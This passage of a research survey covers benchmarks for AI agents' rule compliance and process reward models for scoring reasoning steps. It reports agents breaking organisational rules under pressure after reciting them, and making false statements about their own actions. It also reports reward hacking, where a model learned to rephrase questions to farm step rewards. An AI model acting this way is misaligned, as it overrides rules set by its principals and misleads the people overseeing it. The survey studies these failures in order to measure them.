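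In the airline tasks, many of these violations were false statements about the policy, the data or what the agent had done. The rest, which made up 46% of GPT-5's violations and about 30% of Mistral's, were forbidden actions, ignored preferences and unanswered questions.

Agents have done better in other tests. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) includes 165 business tasks with at least one explicit prohibition. In 2,640 trials of these tasks, agents respected every prohibition 91.2% of the time but met all the requirements only 66.8% of the time, so they failed more often by leaving something undone than by doing something forbidden.

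Compliance and competence also tend to rise together. *ANCHOR* (2026), which tests coding agents on software projects, reports rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 between the two across combinations of model and coding tool. But Claude Opus 4.8, running in the coding tool Cline, completed 43.6% of the tasks and met every item on the checklist in only 19.0%, so it completed at least 24.6% of the tasks without meeting every item.

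The rules may come from people other than the user. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 workplace scenarios in which an agent cannot fully complete its task without breaking a rule. For example, the finance department requires two people to sign off every payment, but the agent can see that only one has. The user has no authority to waive the rule. A program checked whether each of 12 open models went ahead anyway.

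When the user stated the rule in the request, the models broke it in 4.7% of runs on average. When the same rule appeared only in an internal document, they broke it in 32.2%. These rates rose to 8.5% and 43.6% when Lee and colleagues told the models to keep going until they had finished and sent automatic reminders if they stopped early. Under this pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the rules that appeared only in a document, while gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%. Since every scenario forces a conflict, these rates do not measure how often models break rules in ordinary work.

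When the agents were under pressure, 98.3% of their violations of document rules came after they had opened the relevant passage. In 87 of 98 violations that another model reviewed, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it. A checker that tested only whether each statement was true would pass the sentence that recited the rule. The fault came after that sentence, where the agent usually put the user's goal first.

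### What rules leave out

Rule checks work only if someone has written the rules. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their checks miss experts' unwritten norms and treat every violation as equally serious. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) shows why seriousness matters. It examined 58 customer-service traces in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score and found that 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. One frequent violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which few customers would mind.

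An agent that does nothing breaks no prohibitions. Lee and colleagues noticed that gpt-oss-20b often used no work tool at all, so part of its compliance came from not starting the task. Tests therefore need to report completion and compliance together.

*AM-Bench* (2026) does this for tasks with incomplete instructions. An agent succeeds only if it completes the task and respects the intended restrictions, including any left out of its instructions. The benchmark can score compliance with the unstated restrictions because its designers know what they intended. Nobody has a complete list of a real user's restrictions, since the user may not think of one until an agent breaks it.

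### Scoring medical reasoning against guidelines

Clinical guidelines already contain written rules. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to turn 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines into decision trees. Each route through a tree became a reference pathway, and GPT-5.2 wrote a patient case to fit it. Sixteen models then received a guideline and a case and had to write out their steps and a decision.

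To compare a model's steps with the reference, a judge model rates how well each pair of steps matches, from 0 to 1. A program then lines up the two sequences in order, pairing steps so that the total mismatch is as small as possible:

pathway cost = sum of (1 − match) over all pairs / number of pairs

Suppose a guideline requires a kidney test, then a pregnancy test, then a prescription, and the model leaves out the pregnancy test. The other two steps match perfectly. The missing step has to be paired with one of them, and the better match scores 0.2. The penalty is (0 + 0.8 + 0) / 3, or about 27%, even if the prescription is right.

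GPT-5.4 had the lowest pathway cost, 28.4%, but reached the right decision in only 63.1% of cases. Qwen3-235B-A22B was the most accurate, at 75.8%, with a pathway cost of 41.2%. To test the measure, two people picked the pathway closer to the reference in each of 200 pairs. Their choices matched the pathway cost 90% of the time, as often as they matched each other. This supports it as a measure of closeness to the reference, but does not show that the closer pathway would be better for a patient, since a good clinician might sometimes have reason to take another route.

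In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) used guidelines to train a process reward model. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a question, a model's reasoning and passages from guidelines, textbooks and other medical references, and had it mark each step 1 or 0. These training labels cost about $20. A physician and two medical students marked 180 steps from six questions, and their marks correlated with Gemini's at 0.74 on easy questions and 0.71 on hard ones. However, Gemini's prompt also included the correct answer and an instruction to give 0 to explanations that did not match it, so its marks did not depend on the documents alone.

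Med-PRM, the resulting scorer, did less well in an outside test. For *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into medical solutions and had physicians review the labels. Med-PRM caught 83.8% of the wrong steps but also rejected many correct ones. The team's own scorer, trained on the same kind of data as the test, did much better overall but was weak on omissions, which guidelines exist partly to prevent. It caught 97.5% of the steps with altered numbers, 68.8% of those with a missing safety check and only 53.4% of those with a missing prerequisite. Physicians who marked the same steps independently disagreed on about 15% of them.

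A model can also recommend what the guideline requires for the wrong reasons. In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) converted guideline recommendations into short programs and trained a model on examples that the programs generated. On 300 cases from guidelines outside its training data, the model chose the right action 68.3% of the time. Two judge models accepted the steps it wrote out for applying the guideline in only about 59% and 60% of cases.

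### Fitting a score to comparisons

Some wishes are hard to write as rules. A pupil may want a tutor to be patient without being slow, and may know which of two explanations is better without being able to say why. The second way to measure preferences is to collect such choices and fit a score to them. A common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each step a score r and predicts how often people will choose one step over another:

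P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Suppose 100 travellers compare two steps. In step a, the agent shows the ticket and asks for approval. In step b, it pays and then reports the purchase. If 75 choose step a, the formula fits when r(a) − r(b) = ln(75/25), or about 1.10. If r(b) is set to 0, r(a) is about 1.10.

Now suppose 60 of 100 travellers prefer b to step c, in which the agent asks for approval of every search setting. This gives c a score of about −0.41. The scores also predict how travellers would choose between a and c, which nobody has compared. Since a scores about 1.5 points higher than c, about 82% of travellers should prefer a. A reward model learns to predict these scores from the text of the steps, so it can score new steps too.

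Predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so no particular score marks the point where a step becomes unacceptable. If both steps being compared skip a required approval, one is still preferred.

A single score also hides disagreement. Suppose half the pupils in a study have learned to factorise and half to use the quadratic formula, and each prefers the familiar method. The two methods get equal scores, as if the pupils were indifferent, though every pupil has a firm preference. Fitting separate scores for each group would fix this, but it requires knowing which groups matter and collecting enough comparisons from each. An average also cannot replace an instruction. Even if most travellers preferred not to be asked, Amira would still have required her approval.

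Asking a person to choose between two steps can reveal wishes that nobody has stated, but only if the steps differ in how well they meet those wishes and the person notices the difference. If both steps send the traveller's passport number to a hotel that doesn't need it, the choice between them doesn't show whether the person cares about privacy.

Shen and colleagues had two physicians compare explanations by MedGuideX and GPT-5.0 for 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. The physicians did not know which model had written which explanation. They made 40 comparisons on each of four criteria.

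| Criterion | MedGuideX preferred | GPT-5.0 preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the evidence | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Valid reasoning | 23 | 6 | 11 |
| Completeness | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Conciseness | 17 | 16 | 7 |

The selection of cases favoured MedGuideX, so the table is weak evidence that its explanations are better in general. It is better evidence that preferences depend on the criterion, because MedGuideX won almost every comparison on completeness but about half on conciseness.

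These studies all provide little evidence about what users want from individual steps. The physicians compared whole explanations, and the annotators in Chen and colleagues' study judged closeness to a reference, not their own preferences. In the airline and shop tests, GPT-4.1 played the customers, so no real customer said which violations mattered. None of these experiments trained a model on users' choices between single steps and then asked those users whether its reasoning had improved.

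### Preferences inside factual labels

Preferences also affect labels that are supposed to record facts. PRM800K's labellers could mark a correct but poor suggestion as neutral, so their labels partly reflect what they thought a solver should do next. Yun and colleagues asked their experts to combine accuracy, relevance and coherence into one mark, so a 0 could mean that a step contained a false claim or that it led the solution badly astray.

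The checker in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) separately analyses whether a step fits the earlier steps, whether later steps make reasonable use of it, whether it is correct in itself and whether it serves the original question. It then gives the step a single label, "correct" or "incorrect", so someone who sees only the label can't tell whether the step is false or merely irrelevant.

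### Persuasive steps and sound ones

Critics of preference scores can object that people may choose a persuasive or familiar step over a sound one. Suppose a fluent but false step wins 60 of 100 comparisons with a plain, true one. The formula gives the false step an advantage of 0.41. Another 10,000 comparisons would make that number more precise but wouldn't correct it if the raters kept making the same mistake. Training a model to raise its score would then teach it to write more fluent but false steps.

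The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Hsu and colleagues cite earlier work in which fluent but misleading output often persuaded users, though they did not test this themselves. Critic models found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless", which shows that raters can miss faults, but not that they prefer faulty work. The first reactions to AlphaGo's move 37 show that experts can distrust a good move because it is unfamiliar. A direct test would pair a persuasive faulty step with a plain sound one and ask users to choose.

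People can also have good reasons to want something other than accuracy, such as the single-language traces that DeepSeek chose to reward. Combining these preferences with soundness in one score causes problems. In the physicians' comparisons, completeness accounted for 36 of MedGuideX's 93 wins and valid reasoning for only 23, so a score fitted to the total would reward thoroughness more than validity.

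Facts and wishes can instead have separate scores. Suppose Amira's agent is considering three steps, and a model trained on comparisons has scored each one:

| Step | Statements true | Keeps Amira's rule | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that only one seat is left, when there are nine, and pays | No | No | 3.0 |
| Pays and sends a clear summary | Yes | No | 1.2 |
| Shows the ticket and asks for approval | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |

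If the agent adds one point for each test a step passes, the totals are 3.0, 2.2 and 2.5, and the false step scores highest. If a step must pass both tests before its preference score counts, only the third step remains. *AM-Bench* and Cao and colleagues apply the same principle when they do not let a completed task make up for a violation.

This check works best when a log, a document or a program can settle the facts. If people have to judge them, a persuasive step may wrongly pass it too. The rules also need to be ranked by importance, since an agent that treated every minor rule as absolute would reject many steps its user would accept.

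Separate scores do not determine whose wishes count. Amira can waive her own rule, but an employee can't waive the finance department's second signature. In Yang's example, planners can add a maximum waiting time, and software can work out whether any plan meets it and at what cost, but the residents and responsible institutions still have to decide how long a wait is acceptable.

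## Whether step scores measure correctness or the chance of success

Separating facts from wishes helps only if the factual score measures whether a step is right. Many step scores instead estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from that step, because of how researchers made the training labels. They continued a solution from each step several times and counted how often it reached the right answer. That chance can be high after a wrong step and low after a right one. People who want only right answers can use such a score as it is, but it can mislead people who need every step to be sound.

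### How Math-Shepherd labelled steps

To avoid the cost of human step labels, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, found a way to produce labels from an answer key. They borrowed the idea from game-playing programs that judge a position by playing on from it many times, and defined a good step as one with the potential to lead to the right answer. Their procedure has five stages:

1. A model writes a solution to a problem with a known answer.
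2. A second model, the completer, receives the solution up to the end of a given step and finishes it eight times.
3. A program compares the eight final answers with the key.
4. The program turns the count into a label. A hard label is 1 if at least one answer is right and 0 if none is. A soft label is the share of right answers, so three out of eight gives 0.375.
5. A process reward model (PRM) learns to predict the labels, as it would with human ones.

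These are called Monte Carlo labels, after the general term for estimating a quantity by random sampling. Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions this way without anyone reading the steps. They then had DeepSeek-67B write 256 solutions to each of the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues had used. The PRM's top choice had the right answer 47.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% for an outcome reward model (ORM) and 45.4% for the most common answer.

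To check the labels, the team marked 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. With four continuations per step, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time. Agreement fell with more continuations, because each extra attempt gives a wrong step another chance to end in the right answer. If a continuation from a wrong step has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, the step's chance of getting a hard label of 1 is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. The labels were also much less accurate when the completer had not seen the questions during training.

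### Two ways the labels go wrong

Suppose a room has 4 rows of 7 desks and 3 of the desks are broken. A trace contains the step 4 × 7 = 27. The completer continues from there eight times. In six continuations it changes 27 to 28 and correctly answers that 25 desks are usable. In the other two it keeps 27 and answers 24. The false step gets a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1.

Suppose a trace begins an olympiad problem with a correct and necessary substitution, but the rest of the problem is too hard for the completer. All eight continuations fail, so the step gets 0 on both scales. Even if each attempt had a 5% chance of success, all eight would fail about two-thirds of the time.

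| Step | Right? | Successful continuations | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 7 = 27, usually repaired later | No | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Correct substitution in a very hard problem | Yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

A PRM trained on such labels can inherit both faults. Wang, Li and colleagues illustrate their PRM with a Hungarian exam question about a sequence that starts at 18 and changes by a constant d. The solution they present as the PRM's correct choice gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d. The PRM gave this step 0.85, although the correct sum is 108 + 15d. The solution still ends with the correct 13th term, −18.

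### The Qwen team's comparison

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team tested how much the source of the labels matters. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on three sets of labels: Monte Carlo labels with eight continuations per step, a larger language model's verdicts on the same solutions, and the human labels in PRM800K. They then tested each PRM on choosing the best of eight attempts at problems from seven collections, where only the final answer counted, and on finding the first error in the solutions in ProcessBench.

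| Source of labels | Training examples | Right answer chosen from eight attempts | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The three PRMs rank in opposite order on the two tasks, but the result for finding errors is stronger. The PRM trained on human labels led by 16 points on that task, with less than a third of the data. Only one percentage point separates the PRMs at choosing answers, and all three did worse than taking the most common of the eight answers, which scored 66.2%.

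The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels did well at finding errors in easy problems but poorly in hard ones. On the grade-school part of ProcessBench, it had an F1 of 74.0, against 68.2 for the PRM trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part, its F1 was 19.8, against 44.3. There it passed only 54.4% of the correct solutions and located 12.1% of the errors, while the PRM trained on human labels passed 86.3% and located 29.8%. One would expect a PRM to reject so many correct solutions if correct steps in hard problems had often been labeled 0 in its training data.

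The ranking reverses because the answer-choosing task gives full credit for a right answer with wrong steps. Suppose one of the eight attempts contains a false step but still reaches the right answer, and another is sound until a subtle slip in its last line makes its answer wrong. A PRM that catches the false step but misses the slip will choose the second attempt and get no credit, while one that overlooks the false step will choose the first and get full credit.

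Zhang and colleagues tested this directly on the ProcessBench solutions that have right answers but wrong steps. The PRM trained on human labels found the error in 38.2% of them, averaged over the benchmark's four parts, while the same model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels found it in 3.8%. One part had only seven such solutions, but the gap was also large in the other three.

Their paper also found signs that some published PRMs had come to behave like ORMs. In four of them, the final step, which usually states the answer, got the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. People often rate a solution by its lowest score or by the product of its scores, and either way a low score on the final step largely decides the rating.

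Multiplying scores makes sense if each one is the probability that a step is correct, but not if each is a chance of success. If a solution's chance of success is 0.5 after each of four steps, multiplying the scores gives about 0.06 instead of 0.5. In the team's tests, PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels chose answers best with only the last score, while those trained on human or model verdicts did better with the product or the minimum.

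### Keeping only the labels on which two methods agree

To improve their data, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the model judge's labels marked the same step as the first error, or if neither marked an error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. The PRM trained on these found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels.

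Agreement helps because the two methods tend to fail for different reasons. Checking final answers can fail when a continuation reaches the right answer by luck after a wrong step, and a judge can fail when a wrong step is worded persuasively. Suppose each method mislabels 20% of steps, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 68% of the steps, and only about 6% of those shared labels are wrong. Real mistakes are not fully independent, so the benefit is smaller. The filter also leaves fewer hard problems in the data, because it drops a solution when the completer fails eight times after a right step and the judge approves that step.

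The team then filtered a larger set from 3 million examples to 1.5 million. The better labels improved the PRM's ability both to choose right answers and to find wrong steps. The final 7-billion-parameter PRM chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, more often than picking the most common answer did. It reached an F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench and found the error in 53.9% of the solutions that had right answers but wrong steps.

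Lee and Hockenmaier used the Qwen team's results to measure how closely a PRM's ability to choose answers correlates with its ability to find wrong steps. Across the PRMs, they found an R² of 0.69, so performance on one task accounts for 69% of the variation in performance on the other. That seems high, given that the three label sources rank in opposite orders on the two tasks. It is probably partly because the PRMs differ in general quality, so the better ones do well at both. When the underlying model stays the same and only the labels change, a PRM can get better at one task and worse at the other. A high score for choosing answers is therefore weak evidence that a PRM can find wrong steps.

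### The case for scoring usefulness on purpose

Some researchers think a step score should measure usefulness rather than correctness. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) want training and search to produce right answers, and argue in *Rewarding Progress* that a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to reach them.

They nevertheless object to the usual Monte Carlo score, because it mixes the value of a step with the value of the position before it. Suppose a search program can keep only one of two unfinished solutions. The first had a 0.60 chance of success, and its latest step lowered this to 0.55. The second had a 0.30 chance, and its latest step raised this to 0.50. The usual score favours the first solution, although its latest step did harm. Setlur and colleagues instead measure progress:

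progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

The two steps get progress scores of −0.05 and +0.20. The full score adds a multiple of this progress to the usual chance of success, so the search depends on both how promising a solution is and whether its latest step helped.

The result depends on which model continues the solution to measure progress. Setlur and colleagues call this model the prover. A very strong prover succeeds after good and bad steps alike, a very weak one fails after both, and in either case progress is close to zero. One way to make a stronger prover is to let a model try K times and keep its best attempt. If a checker can always recognise a right answer, this turns a chance of success q into:

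1 − (1 − q)^K

Suppose q is 0.10 after a bad step and 0.30 after a good one.

| Attempts (K) | Chance after the bad step | Chance after the good step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Four attempts distinguish the steps best in this example. In the team's search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, K = 4 also worked better than smaller or larger values. A prover can be weaker than the model it helps. When the team trained models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, the 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both.

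Searching with the combined score was more than 8% more accurate than ranking finished solutions with an ORM. Training with it gave more than 7% higher accuracy than training with outcome rewards alone, and needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. The trained model also solved problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. These tests all graded final answers, so they support using progress scores to get correct answers but don't show that the steps were sound. A false step that happened to prompt a useful check would earn a positive score.

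### Scores that state their own uncertainty

A Monte Carlo label is rough even as an estimate of the chance of success. If the true chance is 0.5, eight continuations can easily produce anywhere from two to six successes. An ordinary PRM learns to reproduce the observed share of successes as if it were the true chance.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, built BetaPRM, which gives two numbers for each step. One, μ, is the predicted chance of success. The other, κ, shows how firm the prediction is, and the two together give a margin of uncertainty:

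uncertainty = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

A predicted chance of 0.75 has an uncertainty of 0.22 if κ is 3, but only 0.06 if κ is 47. BetaPRM is trained on how many of 16 continuations succeeded. A firm prediction scores best if it is close to the observed share of successes and worst if it is far from it, so the model learns to make firm predictions only where they tend to be accurate.

Using BetaPRM instead of an ordinary PRM to choose among 16 attempts raised accuracy on maths problems with images by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the underlying model. Li and colleagues also used the uncertainty estimates to stop generating attempts once one was clearly ahead, which reduced the text generated by up to a third. But BetaPRM was hardly any better at finding wrong steps. Its scores on that task were within about 1.2 points of the ordinary PRM's, and in one case lower. BetaPRM's uncertainty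 estimates are about the chance of success, so a wrong step that models reliably repair can get a high score with little uncertainty.

The chance of success also depends on who continues the solution. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a PRM's error into two parts:

score − chance for the model in use = (score − chance for the labelling model) + (chance for the labelling model − chance for the model in use)

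Suppose the labelling model succeeds 80% of the time from a certain step and a weaker model succeeds 50% of the time. A process reward model (PRM) that perfectly predicts the labelling model's chance of success gives 0.8, which is 0.3 too high for the weaker model. To correct for both this difference between models and the PRM's own prediction errors, Qiao and colleagues train several predictors on the same underlying model. Another network learns which predictor to rely on for a given step, using examples the predictors were not trained on. A final adjustment gives more weight to the lower predictions.

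The average gap between predicted and observed success fell from 0.257 for an ordinary PRM to 0.186. BetaPRM's gap was 0.286, so stating its uncertainty did not make its main prediction more accurate in this test. Accuracy at choosing from 16 attempts rose from 55.0% to 56.5%. The score still measures the chance of success rather than correctness. The step 4 × 7 = 27 is false whichever model writes the next line, but the chance of recovering from it depends on the model.

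### Modelling the repair

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, try to represent both the wrong step and its repair. Their PRM estimates two probabilities for each step: that it would break reasoning that was valid so far, and that it would repair reasoning that already contained an error. If p is the probability that the reasoning is valid, each step updates it as follows:

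new p = old p × (1 − break) + (1 − old p) × repair

The reasoning about the desks starts with p = 1. If the PRM gives "4 × 7 = 27" a break probability of 0.9, p falls to 0.10. Suppose the next step corrects 27 to 28 and gets a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.8. Then p rises to 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.8, or about 0.82. The false step keeps its low score, whereas a Monte Carlo label would have given it credit for the later repair.

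The PRM learns from a fifth of the human labels in PRM800K and from a larger set of solutions labelled only by outcome. The human labels apply to individual steps, while the outcome labels apply only to the last value of p. Because each value of p depends on the earlier ones, the outcome labels also affect how the model scores earlier steps. Gan and colleagues trained versions with each kind of label alone.

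| Labels | Right answers chosen from several attempts | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Human step labels only | 72.0% | 58.3 |
| Outcome labels only | 74.2% | 56.2 |
| Both | 74.4% | 65.8 |

Using outcome labels alone worked nearly as well for choosing answers but lowered the score for finding errors by 9.6 points, which agrees with the Qwen team's result. The evidence for the repair estimate itself is weaker. PRM800K's annotators stopped at the first error, so their labels contain few repairs, and the estimates were checked against another language model's judgements of about 10,000 pairs of steps. Removing the repair probability lowered the ProcessBench score by only 1.3 points, but that score is based on finding the first error, with no credit for recognising a recovery.

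### When the score becomes a reward

Using a PRM to choose among finished solutions doesn't change the model that writes them, but training the model on the PRM's scores does. That training encourages reward hacking, which led DeepSeek to leave PRMs out of R1.

Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step with a strong prover's chance of solving the problem from that point. The model they were training learned only to rephrase the question, and it never solved the problem. A strong prover can solve a problem just as well from a rephrased question, so each rephrasing kept a high score. Ten rephrasings that score 0.9 each would earn a total reward of 9.

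Rewarding progress removes this loophole. The changes in the chance of success add up to the final chance minus the starting chance, so a rephrasing that leaves the chance at 0.9 earns nothing. If the PRM misjudges the chance, though, a model can still learn to write the steps that the PRM overrates. Scoring correctness wouldn't have prevented the rephrasing either, because an accurate restatement of the question is a sound step. A training reward therefore needs some measure of usefulness even when the aim is sound reasoning.

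In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues used their PRM as a reward to train a small model, which raised its accuracy on competition problems from 28.6% to 33.0%. Before this training, choosing among the model's solutions with the PRM gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. Afterwards, the PRM gave 41.1% and the majority vote 42.3%. The team attributes this reversal to the PRM being too weak to judge the improved model. But the model may instead have learned to write mistakes that the PRM overlooks, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

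The 2026 comparison by Gan and colleagues shows how much a PRM's training labels can matter. They built PRMs on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and used them for rewards in training only when every attempt at a problem had failed. In that case GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, gets no signal from the answers. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of maths problems.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
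| None | 59.2% |
| Answer rewards only | 63.0% |
| With a PRM trained on human step labels | 59.8% |
| With a PRM trained on outcome labels | 61.6% |
| With a PRM trained on both | 65.4% |

Adding a PRM trained on only one kind of label gave worse results than using answers alone, and the PRM trained on human labels removed most of the gain. The model may have exploited the PRM's mistakes, or the scores may have been poor guidance.

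The mixed labels improved accuracy mainly on one competition, the AIME, where it was 38.9% with the mixed PRM and 23.3% with answer rewards only. On the other five sets, accuracy averaged 70.7% with the mixed PRM and 70.9% with answer rewards only. The tests graded only final answers, so they don't show whether any of the rewards made the steps sounder.

### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers can't tell what a score tracks from its training alone. Uesato and colleagues trained their ORM on outcomes, but its scores matched people's step labels more often than they matched the outcomes. A direct test needs steps that are known to be correct but unlikely to lead to a right answer, or incorrect but likely to lead to one.

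Experts would first mark each step as right or wrong on its own. Several completers would then each continue from the step many more than eight times to measure the chance of success. The researchers would pick equal numbers of steps from four groups and have the PRM score them without access to the text that follows.

| Step | If the score tracks correctness | If it tracks the chance of success |
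|---|---|---|
| Right, success likely | High | High |
| Right, success unlikely | High | Low |
| Wrong, success likely | Low | High |
| Wrong, success unlikely | Low | Low |

The middle two rows distinguish the explanations. Many scores would probably reflect both correctness and the chance of success. If the four groups averaged 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2, correctness would add 0.2 to the score and a high chance of success would add 0.5, so the score would mainly track the chance of success. Using several completers provides a second check, because a step that only strong models can recover from is equally wrong for every completer, but the chance of success after it varies between them.

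The 160 steps that Wang, Li and colleagues marked by hand had both kinds of label, but they came from grade-school problems, where a right step usually leads to a right answer. The test needs problems hard enough to produce many right steps that don't lead to a right answer and many wrong steps that models later correct. To learn how optimizing for each score affects reasoning, researchers could then use it as a reward in training and have experts who had no part in producing the labels count the wrong steps in the new traces.

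## How often right answers come with wrong steps

The value of training models to write sound steps depends partly on how often a right answer comes with a wrong step. Researchers usually measure this with the trace error rate. Published rates for individual models range from 0.6% to 83.8%, and much of that range comes from researchers counting different things as wrong.

### The ProcessBench rates

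The best-known rates come from ProcessBench (Zheng and colleagues, December 2024), the collection that contains the cosine solution. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote its 3,400 solutions to problems from four public sets. Half of the solutions have the right final answer. Three people with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the earliest error in each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth reader and then a fifth, until three gave the same verdict. The team dropped any solution on which no three readers agreed.

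| Problem set | Right-answer solutions | With a wrong step | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

Every model's rate was higher on the harder problems, and no model was much worse than the others. The rate can rise even if unsound reasoning is no more likely to reach the right answer on hard problems than on easy ones. Suppose a sound trace always ends in the right answer and an unsound one does so 10% of the time. If 90 of 100 traces are sound, 91 answers will be right, and one of those (1.1%) will come from an unsound trace. If 10 of 100 are sound, 19 answers will be right, and 9 of those (47%) will come from unsound traces. By the same arithmetic, a model's rate on a set of problems should fall as it gets better at solving them,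 so the 2024 rates are a poor guide to current models.

Some of these right answers may come from memory. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses the name "miracle steps" for jumps to a right answer that the preceding reasoning does not support. When models in one of its tests had to answer without reasoning, the right answer was still often among their top candidates, especially on problems where they had made a miracle step. Some problems also have so few plausible answers that a guess can succeed.

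The way Zheng and colleagues chose solutions limits what the rates show. They sampled so that neither the weakest nor the strongest models dominated, so each rate describes a mixture of models that nobody uses in practice. They also dropped about 30% of the solutions because the experts could not agree on them. The experts disagreed more often about faulty solutions. On Omni-MATH, the first three experts agreed on 80.1% of the solutions eventually judged error-free but only 47.8% of those judged to contain an error. Experts who all saw an error but placed it in different steps also counted as disagreeing. The dropped solutions therefore probably contained more errors than those that were kept, which would make the published rates too low.

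Dropping solutions could have changed the error rate substantially. If the 30% applied equally to Omni-MATH's right-answer solutions, the team dropped about 214 to arrive at 500. The error rate before dropping them would be 36% if none of the 214 had an error and 66% if all of them did.

### Frontier models on hard physics questions

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) studied much stronger models. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 physics questions in numbered steps, which gave 237 traces. From Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions, they chose questions that needed several steps of reasoning and had one exact answer, partly to make guessing harder.

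The final verdicts were based on two sets of labels, one from physicists and one from language models. The physicists read 174 of the 237 traces. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, and GPT-5.5 argued against its labels. Claude then decided on its final labels after seeing those arguments and the labels GPT-5.5 had produced independently. The lead author combined the two sets and settled the disputes without knowing which labels came from people.

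A step counted as wrong if it stated something false about the problem, the physics or the trace's own earlier reasoning, even if the trace later corrected it. A missing justification did not count, and an abandoned approach counted only if it included a false statement.

Of the 237 traces, 154 reached the right answer, and 24 of those (15.6%) contained an error. Yeadon and colleagues collected the traces mainly to test whether models can find such errors when given the answer, but the labels are also the most detailed evidence on the effects of hidden errors. The rate is well below the 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The gap is weak evidence of progress, because the subject is different and ProcessBench also counts a missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity.

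### What the 24 errors did

Eight of the errors were in passages that the models later abandoned or corrected. On a question about quantum channels, one model stated that a matrix had rank 1. Several steps later it worked out that the rank was d, and it reached the right answer. No later step relied on the false statement.

Seven of the errors were in side claims that the answer did not need. One problem was to find the amplitude of a wave after it passed through a slab whose properties change over time. The model treated the wavenumber as fixed, but the boundary fixes the frequency instead. This made its explanation of the phase wrong but did not affect the amplitude. Someone reading the solution to learn about such waves would still have learned something false.

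Another seven were slips in algebra or arithmetic that did not change the final answer. In one derivation, a model introduced the same extra factor, equal to 1 or −1, into two expressions. The two copies multiplied to 1, so the final formula was right. The same slip could have produced a wrong answer on a question that used only one of the expressions.

Only two errors broke the argument for the answer. The first was on a question about whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a particular resonance frequency. The model argued that an amplitude goes down and answered "down". The frequency does go down, because the mute adds mass, but the model's argument was about the amplitude. The second was on a question about how many of a set of values lie below 14. The model wrongly claimed that each value above zero occurs exactly twice. The two values it took to be equal are about 11.79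 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so its count was still right.

The rate depends heavily on which of these errors a person cares about:

| What counts as a hidden error | Traces | Share of the 154 right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Any false statement | 24 | 15.6% |
| The same, without repaired or exploratory errors | 16 | 10.4% |
| The same, without side claims either | 9 | 5.8% |
| Only a failure of the supporting argument | 2 | 1.3% |

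These counts are small, so the rates are imprecise. A standard 95% interval runs from about 11% to 22% for the overall rate and from about 0.4% to 4.6% for broken arguments. Both intervals are too narrow because they treat the traces as independent, although up to three of them answer the same question. If a second reader moved one of the seven slips into the last class, the number of broken arguments would rise from two to three. Yeadon and colleagues therefore present the two cases as illustrations, not as an estimate of how common such failures are. They also note that the people and models that assigned the labels had the reference answer, which may have made subtle errors easier to miss when a trace agreed with it.

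### Errors in longer traces

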